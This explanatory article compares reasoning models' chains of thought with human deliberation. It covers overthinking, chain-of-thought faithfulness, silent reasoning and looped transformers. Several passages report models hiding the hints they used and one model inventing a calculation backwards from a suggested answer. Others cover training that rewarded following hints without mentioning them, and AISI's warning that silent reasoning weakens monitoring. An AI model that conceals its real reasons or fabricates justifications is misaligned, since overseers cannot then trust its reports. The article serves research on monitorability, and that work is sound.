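Psychologists also use response times to study stereotypes. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. They are usually slower when one key is for men and family and the other is for women and career than when the pairings are reversed.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the test by counting the tokens a model uses to answer. For instance, they told a model to categorise men as related to family and women as related to career, then asked it where "Steve" belongs. In their illustration, the model uses 192 tokens to answer "family", and 64 to answer "career" under the opposite instruction.

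They ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used significantly more tokens on the unexpected pairings in nine of the tests, and 53% more on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight, with smaller differences. All five models showed the effect in a test about flowers and insects, so it isn't specific to prejudice against groups of people. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) says the models took longer over information that defied stereotypes, "just like humans".

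Although the two results are alike, the extra effort may mean something different in models than in people. People taking the test have no time to deliberate, and psychologists interpret their delay as a sign that a fast, automatic association is interfering. The models had no time pressure and spent their extra tokens reasoning explicitly about an instruction that was already clear. Lee and Lai acknowledge the difference in time pressure and interpret both results as measures of efficiency. They also examined what the models wrote and found that it didn't readily explain the extra tokens.

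Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the tests about race and gender, using more tokens on the stereotypical pairings. It often recognised the test by name and wrote about bias much more than the other models. Lee and Lai think its safety training is probably responsible. If so, how much a model thinks about a question depends on both how hard the question is and what its developer trained it to be careful about.

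### When thinking makes the answer worse

Deliberation sometimes makes people worse at things they would otherwise do well. For example, someone who describes a face in words may then find it harder to recognise. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks from psychology in which verbal thinking hurts people's performance.

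Models also did worse with a chain of thought on three of the six tasks: recognising faces, sorting things into categories that have exceptions, and learning a hidden pattern from examples. In the pattern task, the solver sees strings of letters that follow unstated rules and judges whether new strings follow them too. People often do better on this task when they rely on intuition. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower on it than GPT-4o did without a chain of thought, though some of that gap could come from other differences between the two models.

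On the other three tasks, a chain of thought made no difference or helped. One task was to choose the best of several apartments from a long list of facts. A person who tries to weigh all the facts soon loses track, whereas the model has the whole list in its prompt. So the comparison with people seems to hold when words are poorly suited to the task, and to fail when people struggle because their memory is limited.

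The same weakness can be useful for reducing bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that people form implicit biases by picking up patterns without noticing, which is the kind of learning that reasoning disrupts. Turning reasoning on reduced models' implicit social bias by up to 91% in some settings.

Longer reasoning can also hurt on ordinary problems. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models for almost no gain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach 418% more often. This doesn't prove that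 the extra length caused the errors, since hard problems produce both. The same paper cites Wu and colleagues, who attribute the fall in accuracy to small errors that add up over many steps and find that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

In July 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues reported a clearer case in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one of their questions, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and you have to work out how many fruits you have. Claude models got worse at questions like this the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's models mostly avoided this mistake but were more likely to mistake a question for a famous problem.

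*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, without necessarily writing it down. When the reasoning that follows conflicts with the guess, the model keeps rechecking its work. Giving models a false first impression changed how much they overthought, which showed that the first impression was a cause. Removing the question after the model had processed it also reduced the unnecessary reasoning. This is one of the closest parallels to a quick intuition competing with slower thought, although the intuition makes the model think for longer, whereas a person who answers 10 cents for the ball usually stops too soon.

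Several quick attempts can sometimes replace one long one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a test on formal proofs, where a program can check whether an attempt is correct. On one set of problems, a model solved 36.4% by making several attempts without thinking, and 34.8% by making a single attempt with full thinking, which used about four times as many tokens. On problems like these, part of the benefit of thinking may come from having more chances to find a good idea rather than from a longer chain of steps.

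### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models break down completely once problems get complicated enough. They used puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

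$$2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

Standard models matched or outperformed reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, reasoning models started to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much. This result was the most surprising, because a person who knows the procedure can solve the disk puzzle by patiently following it.

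Alex Lawsen replied within days, listing Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had scored zero for failing to solve them. He also argued that the models had run out of room to write their moves, and showed that the models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

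The point about impossible puzzles was correct, but lack of room explains only part of the result. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, far over the models' limit of 64,000. But ten disks would take only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, let models give their moves in stages. The models still failed at around eight disks, but they easily solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when those puzzles had solutions.

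A small error rate could produce much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the seven-disk puzzle in 88% of attempts, the ten-disk puzzle in 36% and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. People would also make mistakes if they had to recite the ten-disk puzzle's 1,023 moves from memory. But such errors don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which remains the best evidence for Apple's view that something was wrong with how they allocated effort.

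In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. They used a separate model call for each move and settled disagreements by voting. People had divided up the task, so the result isn't evidence that a single chain of thought could have solved it. Still, the models of 2026 have settled open questions in mathematics, so it is hard to maintain that their reasoning is an illusion or that it fails at some modest level of complexity.

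### Memory, effort and stopping

Most people can keep about seven digits in mind, whereas a model can refer to any of the tens of thousands of tokens in its chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof relies on the model's ability to look up exactly the earlier result it needs. In this respect, a chain of thought is more like working on paper than thinking in your head. But the model can't cross anything out, so a bad idea stays in the text and can keep influencing what comes next. This may be part of why DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to ways of setting up a problem that it has already tried.

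People decide how hard to think partly by how much they care about the answer and how tired they are. *Exstill* (2026) notes that a model's effort can instead be set by the user or developer, from none to the maximum in OpenAI's case. The effect of this setting varies widely. Hu and Wang found almost no effect on arithmetic in GPT-OSS, whereas *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that in one decision task GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium.

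A person stops thinking when they are satisfied, bored or out of time, whereas a model stops when it generates the token that marks the end of its reasoning. It generates this token in the same way as any other, and can do so at the wrong time. According to the survey on reasoning models, some models discard a correct answer they have been given and continue reasoning, which would look strange in a person.

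Training helps to explain this. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer gets the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100, so the reward does little to discourage long answers. Group-relative policy optimisation also divides the advantage by the length of the attempt, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but a tenth of that if it has 10,000.

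Developers can add a cost for thinking. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, gave correct answers a bonus that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. The share of the bonus that the model keeps is

$$\lambda = e^{-\alpha T/\tau}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens it wrote, τ is the average number that a reference model needed for the same problem, and α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. If the reference model always solves the problem, an answer of average length keeps 41% of the bonus. If it succeeds one time in ten, the same length keeps 91%. An answer without any thinking keeps it all, if it is correct. In effect, the model pays for long thought on easy problems and gets it almost free on hard ones.

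Shim and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights this way. On the 2024 AIME, it used 28% fewer tokens, and the chance that at least one of three attempts was right rose from 46% to 56%. On easier school problems, its accuracy also improved, but its answers got longer, from 590 tokens to 1,052. The original model's reasoning on easy problems had apparently been too short.

### Thinking as a rewarded action

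A model's habits of thought are the ones that earned a reward in training. A person's habits also depend partly on what has worked before, but a person can check whether a step follows. When training rewards only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps follow.

When Hanna and Corrado apply their definition of thinking to language, they count text as thought if it isn't itself graded. For a reasoning model, that means everything before the final answer. Their theory predicts that reinforcement learning will encourage thinking only if thinking already improves the starting model's chances of success.

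Hanna and Corrado had 11 models add five four-digit numbers, with and without the correct running totals in the prompt. With the totals, the models only had to do the final addition, and accuracy rose for every model, from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7B. The experiment shows that correct intermediate steps help a model, but not that these models would have produced them on their own.

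Their other experiment includes the learning and takes place in a much simpler world. A small transformer controlled an agent on a grid of 25 squares. It first learned to imitate another agent that wandered between two opposite corners. That agent output "A" before heading for the lower right and "B" before heading for the upper left, though the letters had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado then rewarded the network only when it visited the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had never practised.

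Networks that started with random weights never learned the task, whether or not they could output the letters. The pretrained network learned it quickly when it could output them. It would output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. When Hanna and Corrado blocked the letters, the pretrained network still learned, but much more slowly. Its first few steps replaced the letter "A", because after it moved down two or three times in a row, it tended to keep going to the lower right.

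## Does the thinking happen on the page or inside the network?

In Hanna and Corrado's grid world, the letter "A" helped the network only because of what usually came after it. The words in an English chain of thought could work the same way, even though anyone can read them as an argument. They could steer the network towards a good answer without giving the real reasons for it. The usual comparison treats the written chain as deliberation and the forward pass as intuition, but either part could be wrong. The thinking might not happen in the text, and the forward pass might do much more than produce hunches.

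### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and in another the answer was in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

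Models also switch answers at random, so the researchers had to correct for this. In an invented example, a question has four options, and the model switches to the hinted one 30% of the time and to the other two 6% of the time in total, or 3% each. Random switching therefore probably accounts for about 3 of the 30 percentage points, and the hint for the other 27.

After this correction, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both acknowledged it less often on harder questions. Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left the hint out and about 1,440 when they mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

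More reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, yet in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on the answer.

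These results show that a chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer, but not that the rest of the chain is useless. A student who glimpses a neighbour's answer and then works through the problem may be influenced by both.

### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University asked whether the content of the reasoning matters. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the path. The search used A*, a standard method that scores each square by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps left. A square 6 steps from the start and about 9 from the goal scores 15. A* always explores the square with the lowest score next. The record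 lists each square when the search finds it and again when the search finishes with it.

Because A* has exact rules, the researchers could write a program to check every line a model wrote. A model trained on correct records sometimes reached a correct path even though the search it wrote broke the rules.

The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with a search through a different maze. The walls and often the goal were in the wrong places, which made the records useless as descriptions of the problem. The model trained on these examples still solved about half of the new mazes of the familiar type, roughly as many as the model trained on correct records. On one unfamiliar type, it solved about a quarter of the mazes, while the other model solved only a few percent.

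Kambhampati and colleagues argue from such results that people should stop calling this text reasoning or thinking. They repeat McDermott's complaint about wishful names, but with experimental evidence to support it.

The experiment is strong evidence that intermediate text can be useful without being a true account of how a model solves a problem. But it used small networks that had never seen English and were trained to copy a rigid format. In 2025, Dacheng Li and colleagues tried something closer to ordinary practice by fine-tuning an open model with 32 billion weights on long written solutions. When all the solutions ended in wrong answers, the model's accuracy was only 3.2% lower than when it was trained on correct ones. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers shuffled or deleted steps within the solutions.

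The two studies fit together fairly well. A search through the wrong maze is still an orderly search, and a solution with a wrong answer still contains attempts, checks and backtracking. So imitation may mainly teach a model the form of a good chain of thought. The model then has to supply the content for each new problem, and a maze-solver trained on shuffled records apparently does this somewhere other than in the text.

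Even text with no content can help. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether a list contained three numbers that summed to zero, using arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. On the longest lists, it got 66% right when it answered immediately and 100% when it wrote a row of dots first.

The dots gave the network more places to calculate in parallel. But a dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so the dots couldn't hold intermediate results and add steps in sequence, as "340" and "68" do when multiplying 17 by 24. The network also needed special training to benefit from the dots. Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced an ordinary Claude model's reasoning with filler in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and the filler didn't help.

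### How Claude added 36 and 59

The evidence discussed so far comes from what models write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a second network that copies the model's behaviour using parts that are easier to interpret, called features. A feature might be active whenever a number ends in 9. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, then changed some of them in the original model to check the result.

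One of their prompts was 36 + 59. The model had to answer immediately, so all of the work took place in its layers. Lindsey and colleagues found two main routes:

- One route estimated the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for a sum of about 92.
- The other route worked out only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

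The network can find the sum by combining the estimate with the last digit. If the estimate is somewhere from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5. The estimate settles the tens digit once the last digit is known, so the network doesn't need to carry.

The last-digit route was also active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation in which the model had to predict the year from a journal's volume number.

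When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the network had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to learn on its own to do them without writing out the steps, and nothing in training makes the explanation match the method.

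The case is a good one, but the researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it misses part of the computation. Claude's explanation also came after the answer, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. A false explanation of a finished sum therefore doesn't prove that a chain of thought is false.

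Another case in the same paper comes closer to proving this. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to take the cosine of a large number, multiply it by five and round down, and told it they had got 4 by hand. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was about 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by five. They traced the model's features and found that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4. When they replaced the cosine with an easy square root, the model did calculate the step it wrote down. So the same model can write out a real calculation or a made-up one, and the text looks much the same in both cases.

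### People misreport their reasons too

A chain of thought could be like human deliberation even if it doesn't give the real reasons for a model's answer, because people may not know why they do things either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave good reasons to doubt that they do in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, all of them identical. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position clearly mattered. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

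In another of their studies, some people memorised word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon". Later, when asked to name a detergent, they were about twice as likely to say Tide as people who hadn't memorised those pairs. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations with guesses by people who had only heard a description of the situation, and the two were usually similar. The researchers concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, using ideas shared throughout their culture. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude did something very close to this when it described carrying the 1.

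In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes with details that could only apply to the wrong picture. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The explanations people gave for swapped photographs were about as specific and confident as those they gave for their real choices.

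People can detect more of the swaps with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through how they had decided. Participants detected about 80% of the swaps in those choices.

If people often fail to give an accurate account of their own reasons, deliberation can't require one. This removes one argument against comparing a model's reasoning with human deliberation, though it doesn't make a model's misreporting harmless.

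In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are unreliable when they explain a decision afterwards, but much better at thinking aloud, which means voicing the thoughts that pass through their attention while they work on a problem. Someone multiplying 17 by 24, for example, can say "340" when they reach that number. Ericsson later helped combine 94 studies and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people performed.

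Claude's account of its addition is the first kind of report, and a chain of thought looks more like the second. But a person thinking aloud describes thoughts that would happen anyway. A model's written steps are part of the process, and the later steps may not happen without them.

### When the steps do the work

The main reply to the studies of hints and mazes came in 2025, when Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a chain of thought can play two roles. It can justify an answer the model could have reached without it, or it can be part of the computation when a problem is too long for a single forward pass. A model can follow a remark about a Stanford professor without writing anything down, because the remark takes no working out, but a difficult sum can require written steps.

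METR tested this in 2025 with a variation on Anthropic's hints. Some of METR's hints were so complicated that models had to decode them in several steps before using them. Models that used these hints nearly always wrote out the decoding. The finding fits Hanna and Corrado's sums, where correct running totals helped every model. It also fits the fixed-depth theorem, under which transformers can't solve some long problems immediately.

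In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how much models use their written steps. They cut chains of thought short, or inserted a mistake partway through and let the model continue, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer often changed on multiple-choice algebra problems but rarely on easy science questions. On most of the tasks, larger models relied on the text less than smaller ones.

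The last result makes it hard to say in general which steps are necessary. A large model may be able to solve a problem without writing out its working even when a small model cannot. The large model may write the working anyway, as GPT-OSS apparently did on Vankov and colleagues' problems, where removing its reasoning hardly mattered. The same text could then be part of the calculation in the small model and a justification in the large one.

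Researchers don't fully understand what each step in a chain of thought contributes, even in competition mathematics, where the steps surely matter. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resemblance to human reasoning undeniable but says it remains largely unclear what makes a chain of thought successful.

### Three minutes without a word

If large models can skip written steps that small ones need, the comparison between a model's silent computation and intuition is also doubtful. Intuition is supposed to be recognition, but Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of a model doing more than that. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas became active before the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.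 It was taking two steps in one forward pass, and the second used the result of the first.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured how much models can do without first reasoning in text. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and strict answer formats to stop the models from writing out their reasoning before answering.

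For each question, they estimated how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for the rest. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human time for a question, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the human time at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 3 minutes and β = 1, for example, a model would get 75% of one-minute questions right and 25% of nine-minute ones.

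GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it, without using human times. On this scale, GPT-5.5 could silently solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days.

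Three minutes is 180 times as long as the one second of thought in Ng's rule. People who spend three minutes on a problem with pencil and paper are deliberating, so it would be odd to call every answer a model gives without written reasoning an intuition. But the human time measures how hard a question is for people, not what the model does with it. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, and a chess master can find in seconds a move that takes a weaker player several minutes. Ward and colleagues think enough of their questions require reasoning that the trend reflects it, though imperfectly.

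The estimate could also be too low. Answering without written working may be unnatural for reasoning models, and better prompts might improve their results.

Written reasoning is still improving faster. An earlier METR study of software tasks done with a chain of thought found a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning in text. This supports comparing written reasoning to human deliberation, at least for long tasks.

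The silent trend may have sped up in the autumn of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong contest students about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6. Going from 6 to 40 takes

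$$\log_2 \frac{40}{6} \approx 2.7$$

doublings, or about 2.8 years at Ward and colleagues' overall rate. These are rough estimates for mathematics alone, and the 40 minutes can't be set directly against GPT-5.5's 3, which covers many subjects and different people. But the 6 and the 40 come from the same kind of test, and the difference between them is large.

Another estimate puts an internal OpenAI model at 25 human minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. It comes from a LessWrong post by draganover, as summarised in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026). Barlark's text is AI-written, so the estimate deserves less weight than the others.

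### Why better prediction brings silent ability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower base-model perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources and finds a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought.

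Pretraining loss scores a model's immediate predictions, and much of the text on the internet, such as "17 × 24 = 408", gives a conclusion without the working that produced it. A model that gets better at predicting such text must be getting better at something the writers did slowly. Perplexity and silent ability therefore partly reflect the same skill, so the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 should have brought a rise in silent ability.

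A calculation done inside the network fails when it needs more steps than the layers allow, unlike the recognition that Simon described, which fails on questions that only look familiar.

The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes the improvement, because newer models usually also differ in fine-tuning and architecture. OpenAI found that some architecture changes also improve silent reasoning.

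### Looped transformers

The most direct way to give a network more silent steps is to run its layers more than once. This is called a looped transformer, and the idea goes back to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer. If $f$ is a stack of layers and $h_k$ is the network's internal activity after *k* passes through it, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k)$$

and the network repeats this before it produces a token. The weights of $f$ are the same each time, but its input is different, since each pass starts from the result of the one before.

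Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. It runs through its 22 layers twice, so every token passes through 44. The model stores about half the layer weights of an ordinary 44-layer network but uses about as much computation per token. ByteDance's Ouro model runs through 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

The fixed-depth theorem still applies to a network that loops a fixed number of times. A network that always passes through 44 layers has a fixed depth, even if some of the layers share weights. The theorem stops applying only if the number of loops grows with the problem, which some designs allow. In the Universal Transformer, a small trained function determines after each pass whether a token needs another, so a hard token can get more computation than an easy one. This removes one of the main differences between a model's immediate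 answer and human thought.

A research model from 2025 with 3.5 billion weights is a good example of how this works in practice. It has two layers at the start, two at the end, and four in the middle that it can repeat as often as its user wants. The depth is therefore

$$2 + 4k + 2$$

for *k* loops, which is 36 layers with 8 loops and 260 with 64. The model can also stop by itself when another loop barely changes its probabilities for the next token, a little like a person who stops thinking once their mind is made up.

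On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, the model gained little after about eight loops, but on school maths problems and programming it kept improving with more. A psychologist would draw the line between quick and slow thinking in roughly the same place, and the model did both without writing out its reasoning. Another 2025 study that Raschka describes found that looping hardly changed how much information a network could store but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems. So a network can reason better just by using the same weights for longer, while its knowledge depends mostly on how many weights it has.

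The number of useful loops can be very large. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) reports a network with only 7 million weights that solved 97.9% of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles and was still improving after more than 20,000 steps. The network isn't a language model, and it did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, solving 13.6% with two attempts at each.

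Liu also found that later loops in a looped network can overwrite correct intermediate results and sometimes undo a finished solution, which the paper calls latent overthinking. The network then has trouble recovering. The new design reduces the problem by learning which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to apply. A chain of thought has the opposite weakness, since it keeps wrong steps along with right ones.

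In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a related method that loops across tokens. The model can feed its final internal activity back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. In tests with GPT-2, Coconut got 97.0% right on a logic task that required planning through a network of facts, compared with 77.5% for a written chain of thought. On school maths the written chain did better, by 42.9% to 34.1%. The researchers found that one wordless step can represent several possible next moves at once, whereas a written step usually commits to one. This may be why Coconut was better at planning.

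All these designs perform steps in order, can use one result to get the next, and write nothing down. This resembles human deliberation, which is mostly silent too, rather than Kahneman's System 1. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing a chess move, for example, normally says nothing. The comparison with System 1 fails when it assumes that silent thought must be quick, which was roughly true of language models when people first made the comparison.

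### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the technique would let the model do more of its thinking "in its head" and write fewer notes to itself.

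OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied this. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred back to that statement. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. He expects that better training and data contributed more to Astra's performance than looping did. Astra still writes a chain of thought, but it uses fewer tokens than OpenAI's previous model to reach the same accuracy.

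Hashim finds the factor of two reassuring because a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. This is right for problems where each step depends on the one before. Doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps a model can take without writing anything down, which is still very few compared with a chain of thought with thousands of tokens.

But some problems have shortcuts. Cup swaps, for example, can be combined in pairs, and on problems like this a network twice as deep can handle a far longer task. Training also affects how well a model uses its layers, as GPT-2's multiplication showed when written steps were gradually removed. So Astra's 40-minute problems are compatible with Pachocki's statement and aren't proof of looping.

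Barlark mentions one piece of evidence that something besides better prediction is involved. In draganover's analysis of one test taken without a chain of thought, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the level predicted from earlier models' perplexity. If that figure is right, a change in architecture is a natural explanation, though a change in training could also explain it.

Whatever the cause, models are getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this makes them harder for people to oversee.

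## Does human thinking divide into two systems?

Looped networks, which take many steps without writing them out, don't fit neatly into either of Kahneman's systems. Some psychologists argue that human thinking doesn't divide neatly into two systems either. If they are right, part of the problem with the comparison is how it describes human thinking.

### Features that come apart

Accounts of the two systems usually describe each one by features such as speed, effort, awareness and control. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that each system's features don't always occur together, so they can't define two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), adding that nobody had measured how closely the features go together.

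Melnikoff and Bargh compare minds to cars, in a passage that the blog post *Two Systems? and Summer Shut-Down* quotes. A car is a convertible or a hardtop, has a manual or an automatic gearbox, and runs on gasoline or electricity. These distinctions are real, but they don't mean there are only two kinds of car. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had pointed out in 2011 that six two-way distinctions allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which only two exist under a strict two-system theory.

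Some of the other 62 are easy to find. A skilled typist starts typing only on purpose but isn't conscious of each keystroke. Learning can be unconscious but inefficient, as when someone slowly picks up a pattern they can't state, although a verbal rule would have taught it quickly. In the bat-and-ball problem, the answer "10 cents" comes to mind only if a person is trying to solve the problem, but then it is very hard to stop. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* lists these and other examples from Melnikoff and Bargh.

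Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, point out that a person can apply an explicit rule quickly and casually as well as slowly and carefully. People can also process logic without intending to. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, describe a study by Handley and colleagues in which people had to say only whether a conclusion was believable. They took longer and made more mistakes when the conclusion's logical validity conflicted with its believability.

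The typist is the weakest of these examples, because deciding to type and moving the fingers could be two processes, one from each system. The example of the slow, unconscious learner is harder to dismiss.

Labels for language models have the same problem. Roitman calls these models System 2 machines because they write one token at a time, and notes that they typically take between half a second and five seconds to make a decision. Many decisions made that quickly by a person would count as intuitive if speed were the only test. If the features don't always occur together in people, we shouldn't expect them to in a machine. For example, a model that wrote nothing down may still have worked through several steps.

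### Two types instead of two systems

Stanovich, who coined the terms System 1 and System 2, had given them up by 2013. He and Jonathan Evans thought that "System 1" wrongly suggested a single system, when it covers emotional reactions, innate abilities and well-practised skills that may have little in common. They wrote instead of two types of processing, and separated the features that define each type from those that are only typical of it:

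| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Runs by itself once something triggers it, without needing working memory | Needs working memory and supports thinking about imagined situations |
| Typical | Fast, unconscious, handles many things at once, often biased | Slow, conscious, handles one thing at a time, often correct |

Working memory is a limited store. A person multiplying 17 by 24 can use it to hold 340, the product of 17 and 20, while working out 17 × 4. Cognitive decoupling is Stanovich's term for the ability to think about imagined situations while keeping them separate from beliefs. For example, someone can imagine knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without believing that the apple has fallen.

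Correct intuitions and quick Type 2 thinking are both consistent with this theory. Replying to Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, Evans and Stanovich doubt that any theory in psychology could meet a standard so strict that it allows only two of 64 possible combinations of features.

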